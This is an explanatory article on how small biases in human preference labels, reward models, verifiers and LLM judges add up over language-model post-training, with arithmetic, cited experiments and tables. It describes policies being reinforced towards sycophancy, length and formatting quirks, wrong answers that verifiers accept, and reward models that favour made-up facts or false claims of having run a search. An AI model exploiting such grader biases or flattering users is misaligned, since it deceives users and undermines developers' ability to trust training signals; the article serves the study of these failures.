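# How Small Biases in Reward Models, Labels and Automated Evaluations Add Up over Training

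## How scores shape a model, and the argument that small errors add up

Developers build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in stages. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The resulting model can continue a document but is a poor assistant. Post-training makes it a better one. In much of post-training, the model writes responses, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Graders can be people, computer programs or other language models, and all of them make mistakes.

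Most of these mistakes are slight. A response earns a little more credit than it deserves because it is long, for example, or because it mentions goblins, a case OpenAI traced to its training rewards in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). Over millions of scores, such mistakes may cancel out or add up to a change in the model's behaviour that users notice.

### From preference labels to a reward model

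The classic recipe is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert's (2025) textbook of the same name divides into three steps. First, developers fine-tune a pretrained model on example answers, so that it responds to questions instead of continuing them. Second, they show raters two responses to the same prompt, record which one each rater prefers, and use these preference labels to train a second model, the reward model, to give any response a single number. Third, the first model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the first model towards responses that score well. Researchers call the first model the policy. Mathematically, it is a probability distribution over the possible responses to a prompt.

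Raters supply comparisons, while reinforcement learning needs a number for each response. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that every response has a score r and that the chance of a rater preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 point gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Adding ten points to every response's score leaves these probabilities unchanged. To train the reward model, developers minimise −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all the labelled pairs. This loss is smallest when the score differences reproduce the frequencies in the labels, whatever the raters' reasons for preferring a response. If raters chose longer answers more often than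 quality warrants, the reward model learns to give higher scores for length.

Suppose raters compare many pairs of equally good answers in which one answer is always longer. Unbiased raters would choose the longer answer 50% of the time, but these raters choose it 53% of the time. For the scores to reproduce that frequency, the longer answer has to score ln(0.53/0.47) higher, or about 0.12. This extra reward for a property that deserves none is the reward gap, written Δr, and a gap of this size is a small per-example bias. Nobody could find the bias by reading the labels one at a time, because either choice is defensible when the answers are equally good. It shows only in how often raters choose the longer answer, and an auditor would need more than a thousand such comparisons to tell 53% from 50% with reasonable confidence.

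Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, use the same figures to illustrate a different bias. They hypothesize that raters under strain come to prefer emotionally validating responses. Their arithmetic shows that a slight bias in the data as a whole may come from a strong bias in part of it. If the raters behind a fifth of the labels lean by 15 points, the average shifts by three points even if the other raters don't lean at all.

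### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

A policy that chased the reward model's scores without restraint could drift into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore often add a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the model as it stood before this round of reinforcement learning. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for a response and the reference policy's probability for it, averaged over the responses that the policy writes. Training then aims to maximise

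average reward − λ × KL divergence

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start their analysis from the known solution to this problem. For each prompt, the ideal policy takes the reference policy's probability for every response, multiplies it by e^(r/λ), and rescales the results so that they sum to one. A large λ leaves the reference policy almost untouched, and a small λ lets modest differences in score produce large differences in probability. Practical algorithms only approximate this ideal, but it shows what they approximate.

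### Verifiers, groups and judges

For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the reward model with a verifier, which marks a response right or wrong by comparing its final answer with an answer key or by running the code against tests. This is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A common algorithm for it is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the policy writes a group of responses to one prompt and the algorithm compares each with the rest of its group:

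advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the policy writes 16 answers and the verifier passes only the four correct ones. Each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73, and each of the others has −0.58. If the verifier also passes one wrong answer, all five passing answers have an advantage of +1.48. Training then reinforces the wrong answer as strongly as each correct one, and reinforces the correct ones less than before.

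Dividing by the standard deviation can also amplify a small bias in a reward model. If 8 of 16 equally good answers are long and the reward model scores those 0.12 higher, the long answers receive an advantage of +1 and the short ones −1. A gap of 0.012 would give the same result. Real answers also differ in quality, so length accounts for only part of the spread. But when the answers in a group are nearly equal in quality, a small bias can supply most of the training signal.

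The Chinese company DeepSeek published the settings of a large run of this kind in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). To train the model R1-Zero, its researchers scored 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers in total. They set the KL coefficient to 0.001 and replaced the reference policy with the latest version of the policy every 400 steps. The KL penalty therefore applied only to how far the policy had moved since the last replacement, not to its total distance from the starting model.

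Many tasks have no answer key and too few human raters, so developers use a language model, called a judge, to grade responses. Judges produce preference labels, supply rewards directly during training, and score finished models, so one judge's biases can enter at several points. DeepSeek used its earlier model DeepSeek-V3 to label 66,000 pairs of responses for the reward model that scored helpfulness in R1. The researchers queried the judge four times per pair with the order of the responses randomised, averaged the verdicts, and kept the preferred and rejected responses comparable in length across the dataset. They evidently expected the order and length of responses to bias the judge.

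An error in any of these scores is a difference from the true reward, the score the designer intends. A false positive rewards a wrong response, and a false negative rejects a right one. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of verifier errors, also adopt a distinction between random errors and systematic biases. An error is random if, given the true reward, it does not depend on the prompt or the response. A systematic bias favours or penalises responses with some property, such as a format or a keyword. It is exploitable if the policy can produce that property often enough for training to reinforce it.

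### Four meanings of "cumulative"

People who say that small biases accumulate may mean quite different processes, and evidence for one process is weak evidence for the others.

A single bias can recur over many training examples. The raters who choose the longer answer 53% of the time do so across many prompts, and each resulting score pushes the policy slightly towards longer answers.

Several biases can also act together. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, examined reward models for biases towards length, overconfidence and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. A long, confident, agreeable answer could receive extra reward for each. Separate reward signals can also combine in this way. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI gave an early assessment of an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering. It found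 that several changes had each looked beneficial individually but may have caused the problem in combination.

A bias can pass from one round of training to the next, because developers often train new models on text that older models wrote or graded. If an older model learned a habit from its rewards, the new model's training data already contains that habit, and a second round of biased scoring can reinforce it. The behaviour can therefore grow over successive rounds even if the bias in the scoring stays the same.

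Finally, a shift in behaviour can stay small while its consequences add up. If a model endorses a user's mistake in one more conversation out of every hundred, ten million such conversations contain 100,000 additional endorsements, even though the model hasn't changed any further. Within one long conversation or task, however, an early mistake can also affect later steps, in which case the errors are not independent.

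### The argument in premises

The case for expecting a noticeable change from small errors comes down to four premises:

1. The errors share a direction: over many examples they favour responses with the same property.
2. Training responds to that direction and makes the property more common.
3. The policy can produce responses with the property often enough for training to reinforce them.
4. Nothing corrects the shift before it has become large.

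If all four hold, the model's behaviour changes noticeably even though no single score looks wrong. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk trace most of this chain for strained raters, and Shapira and colleagues analyse it formally for sycophancy.

A shared direction matters because the policy uses one set of parameters for all prompts. An update that lengthens an answer about cooking also slightly changes how the model answers a question about tax. If thousands of updates have the same bias, they push the parameters the same way, whereas unrelated errors would push them in different directions.

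How strongly training responds to the same labels depends on λ. In the ideal solution, a reward gap Δr multiplies the odds of the favoured response by e^(Δr/λ). With λ = 1, the gap of 0.12 multiplies the odds of the longer answer by 1.13, which few users would notice. With λ = 0.1, it multiplies them by 3.3, and a policy that started out writing the long and short versions equally often would end up writing the long one about 77% of the time.

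The third premise is needed because reinforcement learning reweights what a policy already does. Shapira and colleagues point out that optimisation can amplify a bias in the reward but does not create it, and that in the ideal solution a response with zero probability under the reference policy keeps zero probability. Length easily meets this premise, since every language model writes some answers longer than others. A verifier that wrongly accepts one obscure string of symbols may do no harm for a whole training run, because a policy that never writes the string is never rewarded for it.

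The last premise is the hardest to establish in general because it depends on everything else in the process: the penalty, the other rewards, the evaluations and the people who review a model before release. It can be true of one developer's process and false of another's, even if both use the same biased labels.

### The opposing view

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk accept that independent errors centred on the right answer average out as labels accumulate, but they rightly reject the sceptic's stronger claim that scale also dilutes a consistent bias. With 10,000 comparisons, chance moves an observed 50% by only about half a point. But if a fifth of the labels lean the same way by 15 points, the average is off by three points in a dataset of any size.

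The sceptic has a better reply about magnitude. A reward gap of 0.12 decides near-ties and very little else. If a short answer is better by 2 points on the Bradley–Terry scale, raters with no length bias prefer it 88% of the time, and raters with the bias prefer it 87% of the time. Quality and length both affect the score, but quality usually affects it far more. Other reward signals can also counteract a bias. In its account of the flattering update, OpenAI wrote that its primary reward signal "had been holding sycophancy in check" until the new changes weakened its influence. This partly supports the sceptic, because a competing signal did contain the bias for a time, but it also shows that the containment depended on how developers weighted the signals.

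In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) set a formal version of the sceptical case for verifiers against the view that training amplifies false positives. A verifier gives every accepted response the same reward, so the ideal KL-penalised policy multiplies the probabilities of all accepted responses to a prompt by the same factor. Wrong answers that the verifier accepts become more common, but so do accepted right answers, and the ratio between them stays the same as in the reference policy. However, this derivation treats each prompt separately. Actual training takes small steps on parameters that all prompts share, often with little or no KL penalty, so a wrong answer accepted on many prompts can be reinforced by every one of them.

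## Which errors cancel and which do not

The first premise of the argument is that the errors share a direction. Some arithmetic shows how much depends on it. Suppose every label carries an error with two parts: a constant bias b, and a random part that averages zero and has standard deviation σ. Over n labels, the biases sum to n·b. The random parts partly cancel. The variances of independent errors add, so the sum of the random parts has variance nσ² and a typical size of σ√n. The two sums are equal when n·b = σ√n, which gives

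n = (σ/b)²

When raters choose between two equally good answers, σ is about 0.5. If b is 0.01, they choose the longer answer 51% of the time, and the total bias matches the random error at 2,500 labels. At one million labels, the biases sum to 10,000 and the random errors to about 500, so the bias is 20 standard errors. Averaged over the labels, the bias is still one percentage point, while the random error has shrunk to about a twentieth of a point.

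Real datasets are large enough for small biases to matter. DeepSeek's helpfulness data has 66,000 pairs, and at that size a bias of 0.2 percentage points is as large as the random error.

### Raters who err together

The √n in this calculation assumes that labels are independent. Raters who share an employer, a set of guidelines and a schedule may make the same mistakes. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk estimate the consequences with the Kish design effect, a formula from survey statistics:

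D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of raters in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between the errors of two raters in the same cluster. If each cluster has 200 raters and ρ is 0.1, D is 20.9. In that case, 1,000 raters who give one label each provide only about as much information as 48 independent raters.

Correlation leaves the mean shift unchanged but makes it harder to estimate. With 1,000 independent labels, the standard error is 1.6 points, so a shift of three points is nearly two standard errors from zero. With 48 independent labels, the standard error is 7.2 points, and the same shift can't be distinguished from noise. The correlation of 0.1 is only an illustration. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters.

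An error can be random across the workforces a developer could have hired and still be a consistent bias in the one dataset the developer trains on. The errors that raters in a cluster share might average zero over all possible clusters, but the developer in the example hired only five. The shared errors of five clusters typically leave a net bias of about seven points in one direction or the other, and hiring more raters into the same clusters hardly reduces it. The reward model learns this bias as it would any other.

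### Why random flips only weaken a verifier's signal

Verifiers give rewards of 1 or 0, so two rates describe their random errors. A right answer earns an average reward of 1 minus the false-negative rate, and a wrong answer earns an average reward equal to the false-positive rate. The difference between them is Youden's J:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

A verifier's J is the share of right answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. J is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for a coin toss, and negative for a verifier that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. GRPO subtracts the group average from every reward, which removes whatever right and wrong answers earn in common and leaves the difference. Random verifier errors shrink that difference from 1 to J. If a verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, the difference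 shrinks to 0.7. The individual mistakes cancel because nothing in the answer causes them, so a wrong answer that passes by luck will probably fail the next time the policy writes it.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turn this into an equation for p, the policy's probability of answering a given prompt wrongly. In its simplest form it reads

change in p per step = −η × (J / s) × [p(1 − p)]²

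where η is the learning rate and s is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J alone sets the direction. Above zero, wrong answers die out; below zero, they take over. On this analysis, noise changes the rate of learning but not its fate, and halving J roughly doubles the number of steps needed.

To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 10,239 Python problems and flipped the unit tests' verdicts at random. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps per run, without a KL penalty. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

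| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction changed where the equation predicts it should. The claim about fate is less secure, because no noisy run caught up with the clean one before training ended, and Rad and colleagues take no position on what longer training would do. The collapse at J = −0.1 was also steeper than such a small negative value would suggest. They suspect that the failing model wrote longer answers, which ran over the length limit and received zero reward even if they were right. That would add false negatives and lower J further.

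The two runs at J = 0.3 differ because of the factor s. When a model is right only one time in eight, a verifier with many false positives passes mostly wrong answers, while one with many false negatives and no false positives passes very few answers, all of them right. At the model's starting accuracy, J/s is 1.56 with false negatives only and 0.68 with false positives only. The formula assumes large groups; in groups of eight, as in these runs, the difference is smaller but has the same sign. Rad and colleagues instead cite their late-training result as support, but that result predicts faster progress without false negatives, the opposite of what they observed.

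### How much noise training tolerates

Some policies learn even when many of their rewards are wrong. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards for whole questions, so every wrong answer to those questions earned credit and every right one earned none. Gupta and Joshi report that with 40% of the questions flipped, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems, compared with 75.85% without noise. At 50%, where J is zero, it failed to learn.

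Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, examined both how errors are arranged and how frequent they are. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each and validated it on another 90. In their main experiment, each time a problem came up, they randomly chose whether to invert all the test results for the whole group of answers. The clean runs scored 0.890 late in training. The average score stayed within one point of that with up to 20% of groups inverted, was two points lower with 30%, and fell substantially at 40% and above.

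The title is stronger than these figures support, as Plesner and colleagues largely concede. At 20% noise, the 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. They explicitly do not claim a general threshold.

Their comparison of error patterns is more informative. With 10% of whole groups inverted, the best score was 0.891, against 0.900 for clean training. When they instead flipped 10% of individual answers or individual test results, the best scores were 0.864 and 0.854, though from only two runs each. Inverting a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage in it and changes nothing else. If this happens with probability p, the expected advantage is exactly (1 − 2p) times the clean one, or 80% of it at p = 10%. Flipping single answers mixes false and true verdicts within a group, which also changes the standard deviation by which GRPO divides, so the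 (1 − 2p) scaling no longer holds.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the test runner with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. The policy peaked at 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and at 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. Each result comes from a single run, and the two judges differ in more than their error rates. Still, the drop with the smaller judge is far larger than any caused by random flips at a 10% rate.

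### The case that noisy data is destructive

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute the claim that this kind of training is robust to noisy data. They started from a dataset that earlier researchers had intended to be entirely wrong, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own mistakes as answer keys. In a sample of 20 of these keys, eight were correct, either because the problem had several valid answers or because the checking software had failed to recognise an equivalent form. Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 Pro, a symbolic checker, a GPT-5 judge and manual inspection to remove the correct keys, which made up 16.4% of the total. This left 12,769 problems with wrong keys.

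The same model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 when trained on these keys than when trained on correct ones, and 10.0 and 8.5 points lower on problems from the American competitions AIME and AMC. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong keys rose, with an average loss of 1.5 points at 10% and 9.8 points at 100%.

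Zhu and Kang found a similar effect with errors that people had made in BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries. They checked 600 training examples and had to correct 372. Five models with between 32 billion and 685 billion parameters were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones.

Gupta and Joshi reconcile these results with the evidence for tolerance by distinguishing random flips from wrong labels that follow the model's own errors. Their explanation is broadly right, and calculating J for each question separately shows why. In the main experiment by Plesner and colleagues, every question has the same positive J because errors are drawn at random each time the question comes up. But when a question's answer key is wrong, the verifier rejects the right answer and accepts the same wrong one in every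 epoch. J is then negative for that question, and repetition reinforces the mistake instead of averaging it out.

The wrong keys in the mathematics experiment also all came from the model's own errors, so they rewarded answers it already tended to give. Zhu and Kang report that the model earned 149% more reward on the wrong keys than on the correct ones, and that its outputs became less varied. When they allowed it several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer problems than before training. The first premise therefore holds here, even though the wrong answers differ from question to question.

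But permanent errors aren't worse at every rate. With half of the keys wrong, plain GRPO and five variants all finished a few points below clean training, whereas Lv and colleagues' model learned nothing with half of the questions flipped. A flipped question rewards every wrong answer and cancels the training signal from one sound question, while a wrong key rewards only the wrong answers that match it. At low rates, the two sets of results hardly conflict. The loss of 1.5 points that Zhu and Kang found at 10% noise would fit inside the intervals that Plesner and colleagues report for 5% and 20%, although the tasks and scores differ.

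### Where tolerance ends

The evidence for tolerance comes almost entirely from Qwen models, which are used in 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy. In experiments by Lv and colleagues, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% of the questions flipped. J was then 0.4, which should only have slowed learning.

With a fixed training budget, slower learning means lower final accuracy, as it did for Rad and colleagues. Developers could train for longer, but their budgets are usually limited, and a policy whose training stops early keeps any errors it has not yet unlearned.

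With a KL penalty of weight λ, even unlimited training may not recover the loss. Random noise reduces the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers from 1 to J, so the ideal policy multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^(J/λ) instead of e^(1/λ). If λ = 0.5 and the policy starts out right half the time, clean rewards bring it to 88%, but rewards with J = 0.5 bring it to only 73%. With a very small λ, both would end near 100%. Rad and colleagues derive a similar resting point for GRPO.

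These limits can combine. In *Noise-Corrected GRPO* (2026), El Mansouri and colleagues trained for a fixed number of epochs with a KL penalty and without clipping, which caps the size of each update. Gupta and Joshi report that random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending largely on the model. Restoring clipping in a short test recovered about six points, so part of the drop came from the training setup.

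### Random rewards that raised scores

Training can raise a model's score even when J is zero, meaning the reward carries no information about correctness. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) reports that randomly assigned rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The effect depended heavily on the model. Gupta and Joshi note that Llama and OLMo2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, improved little or got worse.

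Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping. GRPO can take several steps on the same batch of responses, and clipping makes it ignore further changes to a token once its probability has moved too far in the direction of the advantage, typically by 20% of its starting value. A token that starts at 90% can't rise by that much, because probabilities stop at 100%, so clipping only limits how far it is pushed down, to 72%. A token that starts at 10% is limited in both directions, at 12% and 8%. Random rewards push up and down equally often, so on balance the tokens that were already likely become more likely.

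One such habit in Qwen2.5-Math was reasoning by writing Python code. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, spurious rewards raised the share of answers that reason in code from about 65% to over 90%, and accuracy rose along with that share. On this account, the random rewards made the model more likely to use a method that already worked for it, but taught it nothing about mathematics.

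Others suspect contamination, that the model had seen the benchmark during pretraining. Gupta and Joshi describe a test that gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems and Llama-3.1-8B for 3.8%. On a new benchmark that the models could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The gains from random rewards also largely vanished on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's release. If they are right, training made it easier for the model to recall answers.

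Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, attribute the gains to the strength of the starting model. They agree that clipping makes outputs more predictable, but find that greater predictability alone doesn't improve accuracy. According to Gupta and Joshi, Chen and colleagues also calculate that the clipping bias is too small to carry a signal, and they obtain gains with models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* responds to the charge of contamination by noting that its training datasets are not among Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources. This reply is weak because the charge concerns the test problems.

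The original size of the effect is also in doubt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that such gains should at least exceed those the untrained model gets from a few worked examples in its prompt, which require no training. A model that scores badly because it doesn't know the expected answer format will improve under almost any training that teaches the format.

More recent experiments count against any explanation based only on the reward. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) compared two versions of OLMo-2 given identical responses and identical random rewards, and one version changed more than the other. In another of the paper's tests, the questions were strings of random tokens. Training went very differently depending on whether the questions came with an instruction to solve a maths problem, and the same pattern appeared in Qwen and Llama models. The starting model and the prompt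 therefore both matter, which fits clipping and model strength better than contamination alone. These results don't rule out contamination as the source of much of the original 21.4 points.

The dispute weakens the J analysis less than it seems to. Rad and colleagues treat the effect of clipping as negligible next to the main term in their equation. When J is zero, the main term vanishes and the remaining effects determine the direction. In their run at J = 0, those effects amounted to 0.6 points on Python problems. Updates computed from random rewards don't necessarily cancel, even though the rewards do, because the update rule doesn't treat all tokens alike.

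### Biases of the update rule

An update rule can also bias training when every label is correct. Standard GRPO, as Zhu and Kang describe it, divides each response's contribution by its length in tokens. If two right answers have an advantage of +1, and one is 200 tokens long and the other 1,000, each token is weighted by 0.005 in the short answer and 0.001 in the long one, so the policy moves more strongly towards the short answer. If both answers are wrong and have an advantage of −1, the penalty on each token is one-fifth as large in the long answer. On prompts that the policy usually fails, responses can therefore grow longer without becoming more accurate, and auditing the labels would not reveal the cause.

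When advantages are divided by the standard deviation, a single passing answer in a group of 16 gets an advantage of +3.87, while each of eight passing answers gets +1. Training therefore reinforces a single answer most strongly on prompts where almost all the others fail, and a false positive that is the only pass gets the full +3.87.

A variant called Dr. GRPO drops both divisions, as Gupta and Joshi note. Zhu and Kang trained it and four other variants with half of the answer keys wrong. Dr. GRPO did no better than the others, since removing a bias from the update rule does not correct a bias in the labels.

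## What small biases reward models and preference labels contain

Averaging does not remove a consistent bias, so the effect of preference training depends partly on which consistent biases the labels and reward models contain. Researchers have measured many such biases, ranging from barely detectable to large enough to put a wrong answer above a right one.

### Pairs that differ in one property

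Correlations alone can't establish a bias. If longer answers score higher, they may simply be better answers. Researchers therefore compare two responses to the same prompt that are alike except for one property, such as a list in place of a paragraph. They repeat this over many prompts and report two numbers. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the response with the property scores higher. The other number is the average difference in score, which Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, call the bias strength:

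bias strength = average of [r(response with the property) − r(response without it)]

This is an estimate of the reward gap Δr.

A win rate measures how consistent a bias is, not how large. The earlier length gap of 0.12 came from labels that favoured the longer answer only 53% of the time. If a reward model applies that gap uniformly, the longer of two equally good answers always scores higher, which gives a win rate of 100%. A slight preference for length in the labels can therefore look extreme in a paired test, even if the reward model has learned the labels accurately.

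Score differences are hard to compare across reward models because each model has its own scale. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark of good and bad responses, Fein and colleagues found that the good responses scored an average of 2.8 points higher than the bad ones under a model from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI) and 10.7 points higher under one from the developer Skywork. A one-point bias would be over a third of the average gap in the first model and under a tenth in the second.

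The pairs can also mislead, because a language model asked to turn a paragraph into a list may change the wording as well. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrite a response to add the property, rewrite the result to remove it, and compare the two rewrites, so that changes caused by rewriting itself affect both. Wang and colleagues use three rewriting models from different companies and look for biases that appear with more than one.

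### Length, hedging, agreement, order and style

Fein and colleagues tested four recent reward models and an older one built on DeBERTa, a small language model. Skywork-V2-8B, which is built on Llama, led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time.

| Reward model | Concise right answer beats wrong one | Verbose right answer beats wrong one | Accuracy lost when the right answer hedges | Favours a user's wrong answer |
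|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 23.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58.3% |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 30.8% |

The length test used school maths problems, each with one wrong answer and two right ones, one concise and one verbose. The concise answers averaged 171 words and the verbose ones 477. DeBERTa did no better than chance at scoring the concise right answer above the wrong one, but it usually scored the verbose right answer higher, so its scores tracked length more than correctness. The four newer models favour shorter answers, which Fein and colleagues attribute to training data that developers had curated to remove the bias towards long ones.

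The newer models penalise length in some cases, but on RewardBench 2 their scores rise with length, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. Longer answers may be better there, or the penalty may apply mainly to padded maths solutions. Either way, a length bias measured on one set of prompts may not have the same sign on another.

To test hedging, the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before an answer. On multiple-choice maths questions, Skywork-V2-8B scored a hedged right answer above a plainly stated wrong one only 26.5% of the time. When both answers were wrong, it scored the hedged one higher in only 0.7% of comparisons, though the hedged answer arguably deserved the higher score.

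To test whether reward models favour agreement with users, they kept only the questions that a model answered correctly without help. They then added a wrong suggestion from the user to the prompt, so any switch to the wrong answer was due to the suggestion. Each of the five models switched on at least 23.7% of questions, which implies a reward gap of the kind that Shapira and colleagues analyse.

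Reward models usually score one response at a time, so the test for order bias varied the order of the answer options within the question. When the options were written out in a sentence, Skywork-V2-8B's accuracy on maths problems differed by 24.3 points depending on whether the right option came first or last. On BigBench, a mixed set of reasoning tasks, the difference was zero.

The fifth bias is for or against the writing styles of particular language models. Fein and colleagues calculated how likely each of 4,800 responses was under one language model compared with a panel of others, and correlated this relative likelihood with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size, whether positive or negative, which is roughly 1% of the variance in reward ranks. For individual language models they reached 0.2 to 0.4. Because this was not a paired test, the correlations could partly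 reflect quality, since text that a strong model is likely to write may also be better.

### Formats, and how little biased data is enough

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, took responses that contained a format, removed it, and compared the two versions. With their 200 pairs per format, an unbiased model would usually have a win rate between 43% and 57%. Five of the seven models they tested show how much the results vary:

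| Model | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Exclamation marks | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (as judge) | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% | 87.3% |
| Skywork-Critic-8B | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 77.8% | 75.0% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 34.5% | 27.0% |
| FsfairX-8B | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 28.5% | 64.5% |
| OffsetBias-8B | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 38.0% | 62.0% |

All five models favour bold text, but emojis raise a response's score in some and lower it in others. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX retrained to remove several other biases, and its preference for lists grew during the retraining.

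These models are now old. When Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on Skywork-V2-8B with 512 varied prompts, bold text was the only one of seven formats that raised the score. When users asked for how-to guides, lists raised it too, so a test on varied prompts alone would have missed that preference.

Results on RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, also suggest progress. In its Hard comparisons, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists an accuracy of 42.1% on these comparisons for an earlier Skywork model with 27 billion parameters, which is worse than guessing. It lists 86.5% for Skywork-V2-8B and 93.5% for a version trained on 40 million preference pairs.

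Zhang and colleagues also measured how much biased data it takes to create a format bias. They removed every example with bold text or lists from a preference dataset, then added pairs in which the preferred response used bold text or a list and the rejected one was the same text without it. When these pairs made up 0.14% of the data, which is at most about 100 pairs, the win rate of lists rose from 51% to 71.5%. Ten times as many pairs raised it only to 79.5%. For bold text, 0.14% raised the win rate only from 57.5% to 61%, but 0.7% raised it to 88%.

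The design helps explain why so few pairs were enough. The responses in an added pair differed only in format, so the reward model could fit the label only by scoring the format. The researchers had also removed all other examples of the format, so nothing in the rest of the data contradicted this. In ordinary data, lists also appear in rejected answers, so 100 such pairs would probably matter less. The win rates also don't measure the size of the resulting reward gaps.

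### Searching for biases that nobody has named

Researchers must choose which bias a paired test checks, and they tend to choose biases they already know about. Wang and colleagues automated the search for new ones. Their program collects responses from six open models to prompts on one topic and scores them with the reward model. A language model then compares the responses and proposes features that are more common among the high-scoring ones. Its instructions do not mention that the researchers are looking for flaws.

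The program tests each proposed feature on rewritten pairs. A feature counts as a bias if the reward model scores the version with the feature higher on average, while a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers that version less than half the time. The program keeps the features on which the reward model and the judge disagree most, and a language model writes four variations of each for the next round. After five rounds, about ten candidates remain per topic.

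The researchers then repeated the measurements on new prompts with all three rewriting models, corrected for the number of features tested, and removed duplicates and features they did not think people would mind. For Skywork-V2-8B, this left 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. On a final set of unseen prompts, 10 of the 17 were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge.

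The oddest candidate was triple spaces between words, which the search found through a typing error in one sampled response. Spelling errors and repeated words lowered the reward, but extra spacing raised it. In the search data, triple spaces added 0.41 points on average, although the judge almost never preferred them.

A more worrying bias favored invented facts. One candidate from the search was to add a made-up quotation from an official when answering questions about events that never happened. Wang and colleagues suspected a broader pattern, so they tested false but plausible details of any kind. Adding such details raised the score by 2.52 points on average, but the judge preferred the responses containing them in only 15.6% of comparisons.

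The method has two weaknesses. It uses one language model's judgement in place of human judgement, and some of the 17 candidates look harmless or even helpful, such as suggesting professional support to a user whose beliefs are causing distress. The search is also unlikely to find a bias towards a feature that rarely appears in the sampled responses. When the researchers planted known biases in a reward model, the program's first step detected them most often if the feature was common in the responses but far from universal.

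How often a feature appears also affects whether a policy could exploit it. None of the sampled responses had triple spaces, so a policy might never produce them. But another of the 17 candidates, claiming to have run a search and reporting its findings, already appeared in 14.8% of the responses about invented events.

### Where the biases come from

Some biases begin with people's tastes. Zhang and colleagues found that in votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, winning responses averaged 192 words and losing ones 160. Lists appeared in 39% of the winners and 32% of the losers. These are correlations, and better models may also write longer, more structured answers.

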